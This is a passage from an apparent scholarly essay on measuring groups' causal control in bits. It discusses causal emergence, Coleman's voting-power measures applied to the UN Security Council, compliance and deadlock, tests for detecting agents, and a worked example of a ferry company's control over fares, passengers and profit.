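Some research on complex systems appears to contradict this limit. According to the theory of causal emergence, which the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and his colleagues introduced in 2013, a coarse description of a system can have stronger causal relations than a fully detailed one. If that were true of companies, a company's decision might carry more bits than its members' acts.

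The theory measures causal strength by effective information. To calculate it, we set a system to each of its possible states equally often and find the mutual information between those settings and what happens next. Empowerment uses the same formula, but with the input distribution that maximizes the mutual information instead of a uniform one.

*When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) gives the example of a system with four states. From any of the first three, the system moves at random to one of those three, and from the fourth it stays where it is. The next state therefore shows only whether the system started in the fourth. If we start in each state equally often, we start in the fourth a quarter of the time, and the effective information is H₂(¼), about 0.81 bits. If we merge the first three states into one, we get two states that each lead to themselves, and the effective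 information rises to 1 bit.

Channel capacity doesn't rise, because we can reach 1 bit without merging anything, by using the fourth state half the time and dividing the other half among the first three.

| Description of the system | Effective information | Channel capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate states | 0.81 bits | 1 bit |
| Three states merged into one | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Hoel compares a coarse description to an error-correcting code, because both avoid wasting inputs on distinctions that noise would destroy. He also writes that a system's causal capacity, the highest effective information that any allowed description can have, is at most its channel capacity. Merging states is therefore a way to approach a maximum that the definition of empowerment already includes, so his examples don't break the limit on group decisions.

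The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks the claim is little more than a "normalization issue". His 2017 blog post, *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, discusses a system of eight states in which the first seven all lead to state 1 and the eighth leads to itself. The effective information is about 0.54 bits in detail and 1 bit after the first seven states are merged. The two figures differ because weighting the eight detailed states equally gives the two merged states weights of seven to one, while the merged description weights them equally. If the two sets of weights had to agree, the detailed description would never have less effective information than the merged one, since anyone who knows the detailed state can work out the merged state.

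Hoel replies in *a primer on causal emergence* (The Intrinsic Perspective) that each level needs its own experiment. A doctor comparing two treatments gives each to the same number of patients, without asking how many arrangements of molecules count as each treatment. Hoel argues that Aaronson's proposal would require us to count the atoms in a light switch before we could say how strongly it affects the bulb.

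Hoel's point about how people run experiments is reasonable, but it doesn't support the claim about control. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) tests for causal emergence using many measures of causal strength and three ways of weighting the interventions. The only combination that shows no causal emergence is overall effective information with states weighted by how often they actually occur, the case Aaronson had pointed out. The wide agreement among the other measures suggests that coarse descriptions often have cleaner causal relations, but relations can be cleaner without any increase in the number of bits.

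This is easier to see in the later version of the theory. In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) accepts that detecting emergence shouldn't depend on uniform weights and stops using effective information as the basic measure. He instead scores a description from 0 to 1 by how reliably each state leads to its effect and how specific each effect is to its cause. The four-state system scores about 0.41 when described in detail and 1 after merging. However, a two-position light switch and a 256-position dimmer both score 1 if they work perfectly, although the dimmer has 8 bits of control over the light and the switch has 1. The score measures the quality of the connection between cause and effect, so a company's decisions could score higher than its employees' individual acts without controlling more.

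Causal emergence still contains a useful warning for anyone measuring a company's control. If an investigator made every employee act at random, their acts would mostly cancel out, and she would probably conclude that the company controls very little. She would find much more control if she varied the company's decisions and let the staff carry them out. The results would differ because her first experiment used a poor input, so she would be wrong to infer that the decisions can do something that the employees acting together can't.

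### What everyone else is assumed to do

All these figures treat the behaviour of people outside the group as a fixed part of the channel. Guaranteeing a result requires a stronger form of control. Game theorists describe it with an effectivity function, which Hervé Moulin and Bezalel Peleg introduced in the early 1980s. A coalition is effective for a set of outcomes if its members can keep the outcome within that set whatever everybody else does. The effectivity function lists all the sets for which each coalition is effective.

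Suppose the water company's nine directors decide by majority and nobody abstains. Any five of them are effective for both passing and defeating a proposal. If those five coordinate, they have one bit of control over the result, whatever we assume about the other four.

Four directors can't force either result. Under other assumptions, though, they can have a good deal of control:

| How the other five directors vote | Control of the four over the result |
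|---|---|
| All in favour, or all against | 0 bits |
| At least one on each side | 1 bit |
| Each tosses a coin | about 0.80 bits |
| In whatever way would frustrate the four | 0 bits |

In the third row, the four get the result they vote for unless all five of the others vote the opposite way, which has a one in 32 chance of happening. The capacity is therefore 1 − H₂(1/32). An effectivity function treats these four directors the same as a single director, since neither can guarantee a result. Empowerment distinguishes them, but only because we assume something about the other directors' votes.

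An effectivity function can provide a minimum for a group's empowerment. If a group can force each of k mutually exclusive results, its empowerment is at least log₂ k bits for any fixed way that outsiders behave. For many groups this minimum is zero. A bakery can make sure that it sells no bread by closing, but it can't force anyone to buy a loaf. Its guaranteed control over sales is therefore zero bits, although few people would deny that bakers influence how much bread they sell. The minimum is more useful where rules fix what others can do, as in a vote.

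Shah and colleagues' model also assumes that all the other agents are using their own channels as fully as they can. This assumption suits robots that each try to keep their options open, but there is no particular reason to expect a company's customers or suppliers to behave that way.

The limit on group decisions holds only if we make the same assumption about how outsiders respond on both sides of the comparison. Outsiders often treat an organised group differently. Nine neighbours who want to build a reservoir may find that no bank will lend to them. If they register a company, appoint directors and adopt accounts that others can check, the bank may lend, and they can then build the reservoir by signing the same kind of papers as before. Organising has increased what they can do by changing how the bank responds. Their decisions as a company still can't control more than their acts can,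 provided we measure what those acts can control now that the company exists.

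## From a group's decision to an outcome

A group rarely gets to choose freely among all its joint action profiles. Usually the members vote on a motion that somebody drafted, the votes produce a decision, some members carry it out more or less faithfully, and their actions lead to an outcome. The group can lose control at any of these steps.

Suppose three farmers share a reservoir. Each owns a pump that can fill it or drain it. The water rises if at least two pumps are filling and falls if at least two are draining. Every spring the farmers vote on whether to raise the level, and if the motion fails, they lower it. The chain runs from their votes to the decision, then to the pumps, and then to the water.

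### Votes, decisions and acts

We could call any of the first three stages the group's action. The votes are what the farmers do when they meet as a group, and someone who thinks only individuals act may count nothing else at the meeting as an action. Three people can vote in eight patterns. If the votes affect only whether the water rises or falls, they have at most one bit of control. But if the local paper prints how each farmer voted and the farmers' customers react, every pattern could lead to a different outcome, which would give the votes three bits of control. Most of this extra control is over each farmer's dealings with her own customers, which the group doesn't settle, so the votes seem too detailed to be the group's action.

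The decision is the first stage that belongs to the group and not to any one farmer. French's account of corporations also makes the decision central, since members' acts count as the corporation's own when they follow from its way of deciding. But a decision doesn't change the water level unless someone carries it out. When we say that the farmers raised the level, we mostly mean that they ran their pumps, so the acts are a natural choice too. However, if one farmer ran her pump the wrong way out of spite, it would be odd to say that the group did so.

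Measuring from the pumps shows only how the water responds to them. Measuring from the decision also shows whether the farmers do as they agreed, and measuring from the votes includes the voting rule as well. If each stage affects the later ones only through the next, the data-processing inequality implies that the whole chain can't carry more bits than any one of its links.

This condition would fail if each farmer ignored the count and set her pump the way she had voted. The water would still follow the majority every year, so an observer would find perfect agreement between the decision and the level, even though nothing would change if nobody counted the votes. To find out whether the decision matters, the observer would have to announce a false result and see which way the pumps ran. The decision is therefore probably the best place to start measuring group control, because we can ask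 what would happen if the group had decided differently while its members' opinions stayed the same.

### Coleman's power to act

The sociologist James Coleman proposed a measure of how easily a group reaches a decision, in a paper issued in 1968 and republished in 1971. Leech (2002), in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices to Inform the Choice of Voting*, explains that Coleman was reacting against game theorists, who treated voting as a contest over a prize that the winners divide among themselves. Coleman thought that most votes decide whether the whole group will do something, such as pass a law, and that members can't bargain over how the result affects each of them.

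His power of a collectivity to act is the share of all possible vote patterns that produce a decision to act:

A = w / 2ⁿ

Here n is the number of members, each of whom votes yes or no, and w is the number of voting patterns that pass the motion. Under majority rule, the three farmers pass a motion if at least two vote yes, which happens in 4 of the 8 patterns, so A is 1/2. If they need unanimity, only 1 of the 8 patterns passes the motion, so A is 1/8. Unanimity soon becomes very restrictive as the group grows, because A is then 1/2ⁿ.

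The United Nations Security Council has fifteen members, five of which (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are permanent and have a veto. Under the UN Charter, a resolution on anything other than procedure needs nine votes, including those of all five permanent members. At least four of the other ten must therefore support it. *Voting Power in the UN Security Council* (Felsenthal and Machover 2014) counts 848 ways this can happen. There are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible patterns of yes and no votes, so the Council's power to act, meaning the share of patterns that pass a resolution, is about 2.6 per cent.

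In practice, since 1946 the Council has not treated a permanent member's abstention as a veto. Felsenthal and Machover also count the voting patterns under this rule, letting permanent members vote yes, vote no or abstain, and the others vote yes or no. A resolution then passes in 9,949 of 248,832 cases, or about 4 per cent. (They wrote partly to correct two published errors, one in Coleman's own table and one in their own earlier work.) On procedural questions no member has a veto and any nine votes are enough, which would raise the share to about 30 per cent if everyone voted yes or no.

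Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, concluded that the UN Security Council's original rules left it "nearly immobilized" and that enlarging it had further reduced its power to act. Hosli, Moody and colleagues (2011), in *Squaring the Circle?*, calculate that this power fell from 2.78 to 2.59 per cent. They also calculate that the African Union's proposal to create six more vetoes would cut it to less than half of one per cent, while a proposal to enlarge the Council and abolish the veto would raise it above 27 per cent.

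These percentages are not forecasts. Leech says that treating every voting pattern as equally likely reflects members' right to vote either way, without implying that they vote at random. Coleman thought that the analysis could contribute to predictions of behaviour but not replace them. The assumption can change the percentages a lot. If the five permanent members always voted together, and were as likely to vote yes as no, the Council would pass about 41 per cent of motions under the same rules. Hosli and colleagues estimated more realistic alliances from votes in the UN General Assembly between 1946 and 2002, and found that their effect was negligible, partly because the United States, Britain and France tended to vote together but against Russia and China.

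A group can also have a high power to act without having control. Leech gives the example of farmers whose land adjoins a stream, any one of whom can pollute it. With three farmers, the stream stays clean in only 1 of the 8 possible combinations of choices, so the group's power to pollute is 7 in 8. But this doesn't show that the farmers as a group control whether the stream is clean. To keep it clean, they would need a collective decision, which is harder to reach.

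### What capacity leaves out

Coleman's measure is a probability, so to compare it with empowerment, we can treat the members' votes as the input to a channel and the result, pass or fail, as the output. We calculated the figures in bits below ourselves, using the formulas for mutual information and capacity.

| Rule | Patterns that pass | Power to act | Capacity | Information if all patterns are equally likely |
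|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three members, any one can act | 7 of 8 | 87.5% | 1 bit | 0.54 bits |
| Three members, majority | 4 of 8 | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Three members, unanimity | 1 of 8 | 12.5% | 1 bit | 0.54 bits |
| Security Council with veto | 848 of 32,768 | 2.6% | 1 bit | 0.17 bits |

The capacity is always one bit because it is calculated using whatever frequencies of vote patterns make a motion as likely to pass as to fail. The votes determine the result under each rule, so when the two results are equally likely, the votes carry a full bit. The members don't need to coordinate for this to happen. Under unanimity, the three farmers pass half their motions if each independently votes yes about 79 per cent of the time. In the Security Council, the figure is about 87 per cent.

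Empowerment therefore doesn't measure how hard it is for a group to agree. The Security Council's capacity would still be one bit if it had six more vetoes or none. Comparing the capacities of two committees won't show which is better at getting things done.

The last column of the table does reflect the difficulty of agreement. If every pattern is equally likely, the information is H₂(A), the uncertainty about whether the motion will pass. It is 1 bit under majority rule, 0.54 under unanimity and 0.17 for the Council. But this figure doesn't show whether it is harder for the group to act or to prevent action. The farmers who can each pollute the stream have the same 0.54 bits as the farmers who can do nothing without unanimity, because in both cases one result is seven times as likely as the other. Coleman's measure distinguishes the two groups, so the two figures together are more informative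 than either alone.

The last column also depends entirely on treating the patterns as equally likely, a common complaint about measures of voting power. Diskin and Koppel (2010), in *Voting power*, use information theory to handle votes that depend on one another. They define a voter's control as the average uncertainty left about the result once everyone else's votes are known. If all patterns are equally likely, each of the three farmers has 0.5 bits of control under majority rule, because the other two disagree half the time and she then decides the result. Under unanimity she has 0.25 bits. In the Security Council, a permanent member has about 0.05 bits and a rotating member about 0.005. Like individual empowerment, these figures don't add up to the group's control, since the three farmers' figures under majority rule total 1.5 bits and the result has only one.

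Using actual votes would avoid the assumption, but votes don't show the bargaining that came before them. Hosli and colleagues note that votes against a draft are rare in the Security Council, largely because members bargain beforehand and usually don't bring a draft to a vote if it is likely to fail. In 2004, France proposed a resolution on children in armed conflict that relied on a report listing Chechnya and Northern Ireland. Russia and Britain objected in private. The members changed "armed conflicts" to "situations of concern", and the Council then adopted the text unanimously. A record of fifteen yes votes doesn't show the objections or the change, or that the members could reword the text as well as accept or reject it. A group's choice among four texts and rejecting them all has up to log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits, while each separate vote on a finished text has at most one.

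### When members don't comply

Passing a motion is only part of the chain, because someone still has to carry it out. Suppose the farmers hire a keeper who runs all three pumps, and she sometimes misunderstands the instruction or ignores it. If she is equally likely to go wrong whichever way they decide, this is the same kind of channel as the faulty lamps. With p as the chance that she carries out the order correctly, its capacity is 1 − H₂(p):

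| Orders carried out correctly | Capacity from decision to outcome |
|---|---|
| 99% | about 0.92 bits |
| 90% | about 0.53 bits |
| 50% | 0 bits |

These percentages are illustrations and not estimates from any real organisation. Even at 90 per cent, the group loses almost half of its bit.

If the farmers run their own pumps again, and each independently follows the decision 90 per cent of the time, at least two of them comply 97.2 per cent of the time. Two pumps are enough, so the capacity rises to about 0.82 bits. This gain depends on the farmers' lapses being independent. If a busy harvest made all three neglect their instructions on the same days, the capacity would be 0.53 bits again, the same as with one person.

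The information from the votes to the outcome depends on both the voting rule and compliance. Suppose all vote patterns are equally likely and a single keeper is right 90 per cent of the time. The keeper's errors then reduce the information from 1 to 0.53 bits under majority rule, and from 0.54 to about 0.25 bits under unanimity. For a body with the Security Council's voting rule, it would fall from 0.17 to about 0.06 bits.

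So far, both options have needed someone to carry them out, but often only one does. If a committee decides to build a bridge, the builders may fail to finish it, but if the committee decides against the bridge, no bridge appears. In that case, 90 per cent compliance gives a capacity of about 0.76 bits instead of 0.53. Even 50 per cent compliance gives about 0.32 bits, because a finished bridge is certain evidence that the committee decided to build it. Anyone measuring a group's control should therefore find out how often the group gets each option when it chooses it, not only how often it gets its way overall.

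International decisions can be much harder to carry out. Cronin and Hurd, in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on the Security Council, point out that sanctions, arms embargoes and peacekeeping need widespread support, even from small states. Embargoes are difficult because one open border may be enough to defeat them. Suppose a country has ten neighbours, each of which independently enforces an embargo 90 per cent of the time. All ten enforce it together only about 35 per cent of the time, and the capacity from the Council's decision to a complete embargo is about 0.21 bits. Each extra neighbour would weaken the Council's control, whereas extra pumps would strengthen the farmers' control as long as a majority of the pumps was enough. An incomplete embargo can still hurt, so counting only complete ones probably understates the Council's control.

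### Deadlock

Hosli and Dörfler (2017) write in *Why Is Change so Slow?* that the Security Council is often deadlocked, for example over Syria, mainly because a permanent member has used its veto or threatened to. We could describe such a deadlock either as a lack of control or as a power that the Council has and doesn't use.

On the second view, the members of the Council were free to vote for action, and no outsider stopped them. United Nations University's *What the UN Security Council Is Not* stresses that the Council has discretion over what counts as a threat to international peace, and that it has chosen to intervene in some situations and not in others. We would say that a minister who signs no decrees still has the power to sign them. If a group's unwillingness is just its members' unwillingness, it seems inconsistent to treat a committee differently.

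The one bit of capacity fits this view, but by that measure a group can be able to do something hardly imaginable. Johnstone (2024) points out that the UN's structure prevents the Council from authorising military action against any permanent member. A motion to attack one of them still has a capacity of one bit, because the formula allows that state to vote for war against itself half the time. It would be strange to describe the Council's failure to pass such a motion as restraint.

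Hosli and Dörfler argue that the founders of institutions like the Council deliberately set high thresholds so that nobody could later use the institution against them. This explains why the Council so often fails to act, but it doesn't show that the Council chooses not to act, because people can deliberately create a group that lacks control over certain outcomes.

Rules like these also move control from the group to its members. Coleman distinguished a member's power to prevent action from her power to initiate it. Her power to prevent action is the share of passing vote patterns in which changing her vote would defeat the motion, and her power to initiate action is the share of failing patterns in which changing her vote would pass it. Under majority rule, each of the three farmers scores 1/2 on both measures. Under unanimity, each scores 1 on preventing action but only 1/7 on initiating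 it.

John Maynard Keynes made much the same point in 1943, when the United States wanted major decisions of the future International Monetary Fund to require four-fifths of the votes. The United States then had about a third of the votes, enough to block any such decision. Keynes objected that the rule would limit America's power to make changes as much as it increased its power to stop them. Leech thinks the Americans were failing to maximise their power within the Fund, but adds that they wanted a veto because they didn't trust the new institutions.

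Whether a particular deadlock is a lack of control depends on what the members want. If all three farmers are content with the present level and vote against changing it, we can reasonably say that they have a power they aren't using. But suppose that the dam is leaking, each farmer has her own plan for repairing it, and they can adopt a plan only if they all agree. Each would prefer any of the plans to none, but each holds out for her own, so the dam goes on leaking. Nobody chose this outcome, and describing it as unused power seems wrong. With three plans and the option of doing nothing, the group has two bits of capacity in both cases. (A score that takes goals into account, such as attainment-based power, may treat the same committee differently.)

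Control also depends on how many members would block a decision. If fourteen members of the Security Council are certain to vote for a resolution and one permanent member is undecided, that member alone has the full bit of control over the result. If we take its veto as settled, the other fourteen have none. The Council still has control in this case, but one state holds all of it. If two permanent members are both determined to use their vetoes, neither can pass the resolution by changing its own vote, so neither has any control over the result on its own. They could still let it pass by both changing their votes, but they would first have to agree to do so.

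## Detecting a single agent in a group's behaviour

The farmers, the water company and the Security Council all have rules that anyone can look up. Observers often have less information. An economist, or an AI system that reads trade statistics, may have only a record of what a group does and a rough causal model of its surroundings. Computer scientists have proposed several tests for recognising an agent from this kind of evidence. They designed most of them for robots and simulated animals, so it isn't obvious how well they work for groups.

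Suppose a country's factories need bearings, which cost £100 a crate from country A and £110 from country B. The government puts a 25 per cent tariff on goods from A, so a crate from there now costs £125. Three things follow:

- A company that bought all its bearings from A moves its orders to B.
- Hundreds of small importers do the same, each looking only at its own costs. The country's total purchases shift to B and the price of bearings rises, although nobody decides either.
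- Three parties in the legislature each propose a different kind of relief for manufacturers. Each party can block the others' bills, so the law stays as it is.

A good test should distinguish a company from a market, even when their purchases look much the same. It also shouldn't rule out a legislature as a single agent just because it is deadlocked.

### A goal or a list of responses

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing a system. A device responds to its immediate circumstances in ways that we could list in a table. An agent has a goal and mostly does what best serves that goal. The test starts with even odds on the two descriptions. It then calculates how probable the observed behaviour is under each one, averaging over all possible tables for the device and all possible goals and error rates for the agent. Bayes' rule converts these two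 results into a probability that the system is an agent.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with four balloons. When it went straight to one balloon, the agent description made its path about 940 times as probable as the device description did. When it ran in circles, the device description was better by a factor of more than 200 million. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned towards another. The test classified it as a device if an agent had to keep the same goal throughout, but as an agent if goals could change. Anyone applying the test to a legislature would need to allow for changes of goal after elections.

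Suppose an observer follows the company for twenty quarters. Tariffs, freight rates and exchange rates vary, and the company always buys from the cheaper country. If she distinguishes ten kinds of circumstances, each of which arises twice, and considers four possible goals, the agent description makes this record about 700 times as probable as the device description, because one goal covers all ten kinds while a table needs an entry for each. If she distinguishes only two kinds, tariff and no tariff, the ratio falls to about 1.4. One change of supplier after one tariff is therefore hardly any evidence of agency, since the company could have a rule for tariffs, as a thermostat has a rule for cold rooms.

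The market gets the same 700 to one, because its total purchases also go to the cheaper country every time. The legislature scores poorly, because if it fails to pass twenty bills in a row, the very short table "does nothing, whatever happens" fits its record at least as well as any goal does.

### Changing the consequences

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) identify agents by asking what a system would do if its actions had different consequences. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe might look as if it is trying to stop the water, but it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. A firm, however, would probably change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to them.

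Their example for explaining the method is a mouse on a strip of three squares. It starts in the middle and can go left or right, but the floor is icy and it slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten. Going right gets the mouse the cheese 70 per cent of the time, and going left only 30 per cent. The test then has three steps:

1. Change the ice so that the mouse slips the wrong way three-quarters of the time, and let it learn this. Going left now works better, so an agent that wants the cheese will switch.
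2. Cut the link between the mouse's choice and everything that follows from it. If its choices still respond to where the cheese is, it wasn't responding for the sake of the consequences.
3. Cut the onward effects of each outcome in turn. The mouse stops caring about the ice if its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, but it goes on responding to changes in the cheese itself. The cheese is therefore its goal, and its position is only a means.

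The company passes because it would go back to A if the government moved the tariff from A to B, and it would stop responding to tariffs if a subsidy made every source equally expensive. Its ordering software might not adapt without help, but its managers would rewrite it. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count a thermostat as an agent only together with the process that designed it.

For the market, the result depends on which variables the model includes. If the model includes each importer's orders and costs, the test finds hundreds of agents. If it includes only the country's total purchases and total costs, the same experiments give the same results as for the company, and the test finds one agent. Kenton and colleagues warn that the choice of variables can affect whether their method finds an agent at all.

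The legislature looks no more adaptive than the rock if the observer makes only small changes. The harm from doing nothing could double and the parties might still block one another. But if the government were about to run out of money, they might well agree on something, and one clear case of adaptation would be enough for the legislature to pass the test. Someone who had never seen such an emergency would wrongly conclude that the legislature couldn't adapt.

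### How well a goal predicts behaviour

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) replace the yes-or-no answer with a score. They choose a possible goal and work out how a system would behave if it pursued that goal with a given skill level and was otherwise as random as possible. They then find the skill level that best predicts the system's actual behaviour. The score is how much better this prediction is than a random guess.

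If a mouse can see which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time, its score is 0.19 nats, or about 0.28 bits. If it always goes towards the cheese, the score is 0.69 nats, or one bit. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score one bit, because the goal would predict its behaviour equally well. The score measures how well a goal predicts actions, not how much the actions can change the outcome, so these are not bits of control. However, the score is always zero for an outcome that the system can't affect.

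Doing well at something easy is weak evidence of a goal. In one experiment, an agent on a grid with a cliff had to reach a target area while a wind sometimes blew it off course. An optimal agent scored 37.8 for goal-directedness when the target was one square and only 18.9 when it was four. Similarly, a company that wanted to buy bearings from any supplier would succeed almost whatever it did, so its success would be little evidence that it had this goal.

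If we again look only at the market's totals, the company and the market both score highly for keeping costs down. The legislature's score depends almost entirely on the goal we test. Suppose changing the law would lower prices in half of all situations and raise them in the other half. A legislature that never changes the law then scores zero for keeping prices low but gets the highest possible score for keeping the law unchanged. MacDermott and colleagues accept that their measure depends heavily on which outcomes one includes, and treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as proof that there is none. The title of a later paper that cites both their work and Orseau's, *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), fits the legislature example.

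Their measure also can't be computed from a record of past behaviour alone, because it depends on what other behaviour would have led to. This may not be too hard to find out for the company, since price lists show what the bearings would have cost elsewhere. It is much harder to find out what would have followed from a law that nobody passed.

### Many agents or one

Whether to describe several agents as one can depend on how detailed the model is. Kenton and colleagues discuss a common design for learning systems in which one part, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring. A detailed model has two agents, an actor that tries to choose actions the critic rates highly and a critic that tries to predict accurately. A coarser model has one agent that seeks reward. Both models are accurate, but the coarser one makes it easier to see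 that the whole system is trying to influence its surroundings, which is a good reason to use group-level descriptions in some cases.

Their method can also count separate agents as one. It assigns decisions to the same agent if they serve the same goal, so it treats a person and a robot that wants what the person wants as one agent. It would also treat the bathers who formed a human chain to save the child as one agent, although Pettit denies that they were a group agent.

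Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simpler causal model faithfully summarises a more detailed one. Suppose the simpler model records how many crates come through country B's port but not who ordered them. It is a faithful summary if any two sets of orders with the same total have the same effects on everything else in the model. It fails if, for instance, the port charges one large importer less than the others.

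*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) extends this approach to groups of agents. According to the paper, earlier work on causal abstraction focused on models without agents, and recent formal definitions of agency covered only individuals. Under its definition, a group is a collective agent if describing it as one helps predict its behaviour, and the members don't have to think about one another's minds.

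A faithful summary isn't enough to identify an agent, since a market's totals can faithfully summarise what its traders do. To tell the market from the company, we need a situation in which the group does worse when each member looks after itself. Suppose the country needs 100 crates. A crate from A costs £125, while a crate from B costs £110 plus 30p for every crate that goes through B's port.

| | Crates from B | Cost of a crate from B | Total cost |
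|---|---|---|---|
| One company buys all 100 crates | 25 | £117.50 | £12,312.50 |
| A hundred importers buy one each | 50 | £125 | £12,500 |

The importers keep moving to B until it is no cheaper than A, because each ignores the delay and expense it causes the others. A company that bought all the crates would stop at 25. An observer who could watch a crowded port would therefore have good evidence about whether there was one buyer or many.

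Even this experiment works only if she specifies the goal in advance. The importers behave exactly as a single agent would if it charged itself only half of the congestion costs. If she lets the computer search every possible goal for the one that best fits the totals, it can find this one, and the market again passes as a single agent. This would be an odd goal for anyone to have, but the calculation doesn't take into account how odd a goal is.

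### Patterns that act and perceive

All of these tests start with a list of variables that might belong to an agent. In *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, Biehl and Polani (2017) start with a larger system and look at patterns within it. One of their examples is the glider in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. A glider keeps its shape as it moves across the grid, but the cells that make it up change, as a company's staff do.

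They say a pattern acts at a given moment if a different pattern could have been in the same place, in exactly the same surroundings, and gone on to a different next state. An action is therefore something the surroundings don't determine. They define perception by sorting the possible surroundings according to their effect on the pattern. Tariffs of 25 and 26 per cent are the same perception for the company if both would lead it to its various possible next states with the same probabilities. A tariff of 5 per cent is a different perception if it would have left the company's orders unchanged.

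The market passes easily, since its prices respond to tariffs and depend on what traders have in stock. The legislature passes too if we treat its members' opinions as part of it, because members with other opinions might have passed a bill in the same circumstances. Biehl and Polani leave goals for future work, and they need an independent way to decide which patterns count as entities. Their definitions help us work out what a group does and what it responds to once we have counted it as an entity, but they don't help us decide whether to count it as one.

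### Choices that fit one ranking

Economists have an older test that needs only prices and purchases. Its basis is revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938. If someone buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she prefers the first. Her choices are consistent if these preferences never form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, and a single ranking can then explain all of them.

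Two consistent people can be inconsistent together. Suppose Ana and Ben each spend £5 a week on coffee and tea, with prices per 100 grams:

| | Week 1: coffee £2, tea £1 | Week 2: coffee £1, tea £2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 250 g coffee, no tea | 200 g coffee, 150 g tea |
| Ben | 150 g coffee, 200 g tea | no coffee, 250 g tea |
| Together | 400 g coffee, 200 g tea | 200 g coffee, 400 g tea |

Ana couldn't have afforded her second-week basket in the first week, and Ben couldn't have afforded his first-week basket in the second, so neither person's choices are inconsistent. But together they spent £10 each week, when the other week's combined basket would have cost £8. As a pair, they seem to prefer each combined basket to the other, so anyone who saw only the combined purchases could rule out a single consistent shopper.

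Passing the test shows much less. If every customer in a shop spends half her money on coffee and half on tea, the combined purchases also fit a single ranking, even if the customers have never met. The bearings market passes in the same way, because every importer buys from the cheaper country.

The deadlocked legislature also passes the test, because the existing law survives whatever bills the parties propose, just as it would if a single agent were choosing and liked that law best. Yet every member may think the existing law is the worst option, as with the farmers who couldn't agree on how to repair their dam. If the parties instead decided between pairs of bills by majority vote, their choices could go round in a circle, and the legislature would fail the test. The result therefore depends on the voting rules at least as much as on whether the group is an agent.

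### Choosing what to measure

The results for the three cases are as follows:

| Test | Company | Market, seen only in totals | Deadlocked legislature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal or list of responses | passes, given enough varied evidence | passes | probably fails |
| Changed consequences | passes | passes | fails unless the stakes are high enough |
| Goal-directedness score | high for low costs | high for low costs | anything from zero to the maximum, depending on the goal |
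| Action and perception | passes | passes | passes |
| Consistent choices | passes | passes | passes if the existing law always survives |

Every test wrongly counts the market as a single agent if we look only at its totals, and the first two can wrongly exclude the legislature. The tests seem most useful for comparing descriptions of the same people. If the crowded port shows that the importers act separately, an investigator should measure each importer's control rather than treat the market as one buyer. If a company's orders respond as one buyer's would, she has good reason to treat its purchasing decisions as the input to a single channel. For the legislature, she would do better to study its voting rules than to rely on a record of failed bills.

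Passing a test is a reason to choose a unit for measurement, but it doesn't show that the unit has a mind, and it settles very little about its moral standing. Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, points out that List and Pettit use separate conditions for being an agent and for being morally responsible. The paper's example is a robot arm that moves a bowl to the sink when told to. The arm can represent the kitchen, has a task and acts on it, so it seems to meet the definition of an agent, but it is doubtful whether it faces a moral choice or could judge one.

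## Firms as a test case

A firm's empowerment depends on which actions and outcomes we count and on what we assume about everyone else. This is true even though a firm seems like the easiest kind of group to measure, since it has a legal name, a board that passes resolutions and annual accounts. Real companies don't publish what would have happened if they had charged other prices, so we use invented figures for the ferry company that cancelled its winter sailings.

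### Which outcomes count

The company runs one boat on one route, at a cost of £5,000 a day however many people are on board. It can charge any of four fares:

| Fare | Passengers a day | Takings | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| £5 | 800 | £4,000 | −£1,000 |
| £10 | 600 | £6,000 | £1,000 |
| £15 | 400 | £6,000 | £1,000 |
| £20 | 200 | £4,000 | −£1,000 |

Each of the four fares brings a different number of passengers, so the company has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of control over how many people cross. But the fares lead to only two levels of profit, so it has 1 bit of control over profit. Both answers are defensible, since an investor would probably count profits, while a town on the far shore that depends on visitors would count passengers.

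Now a rival starts sailing the same route for £10, with room for everybody, and never changes its fare. Passengers take the cheaper boat, or split evenly if the fares are equal. The company's control changes as follows:

| Outcome counted | Without the rival | With the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Fare the company charges | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Passengers it carries | 2 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Its daily profit | 1 bit | 1.58 bits |
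| Cheapest fare on the route | 2 bits | 1 bit |

Oddly, competition has increased the company's control over its profit. It now loses £1,000 a day if it charges £5, £2,000 if it charges £10, and £5,000 at either of the higher fares, so it can reach three results instead of two. All three are losses, but the formula counts only how many there are. Measuring control over a longer period gives a more sensible answer. If the company has no other money, it will go out of business within two years whatever it charges, so it has zero control over whether it is still sailing by then.

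### Who is in the company

The obvious boundary is the legal one. In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, Kuipers (2012) argues that corporations are already artificial agents living among us, and that most of them depend on a legal charter to exist. He also points out that corporations can split, merge and own one another in ways that people can't. If the ferry company moved its boat and crew into a subsidiary, only a few office staff would remain on its own payroll, though everyone would still be doing the same job.

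Directors and employees belong to the company when they act in their roles, which is roughly what French's decision structure is meant to pick out. Shareholders are harder to place. They take part in the company's decision procedure when they vote at a general meeting to replace the directors, but they act for themselves when they sell their shares. A majority owner who dictates every fare could count either as part of the company or as an outsider using it.

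Contractors and software can change the result much more. Suppose the company rents pricing software from a contractor. The board sets it either to fill the boat or to maximise takings, and the software then picks one of the four fares each morning of a ninety-day season. If the software counts as part of the company's surroundings, the company has at most 1 bit of control over the season's fares. The maximum rises to 180 bits if the software's choices count as the company's own, because there are 4⁹⁰ possible sequences of fares.

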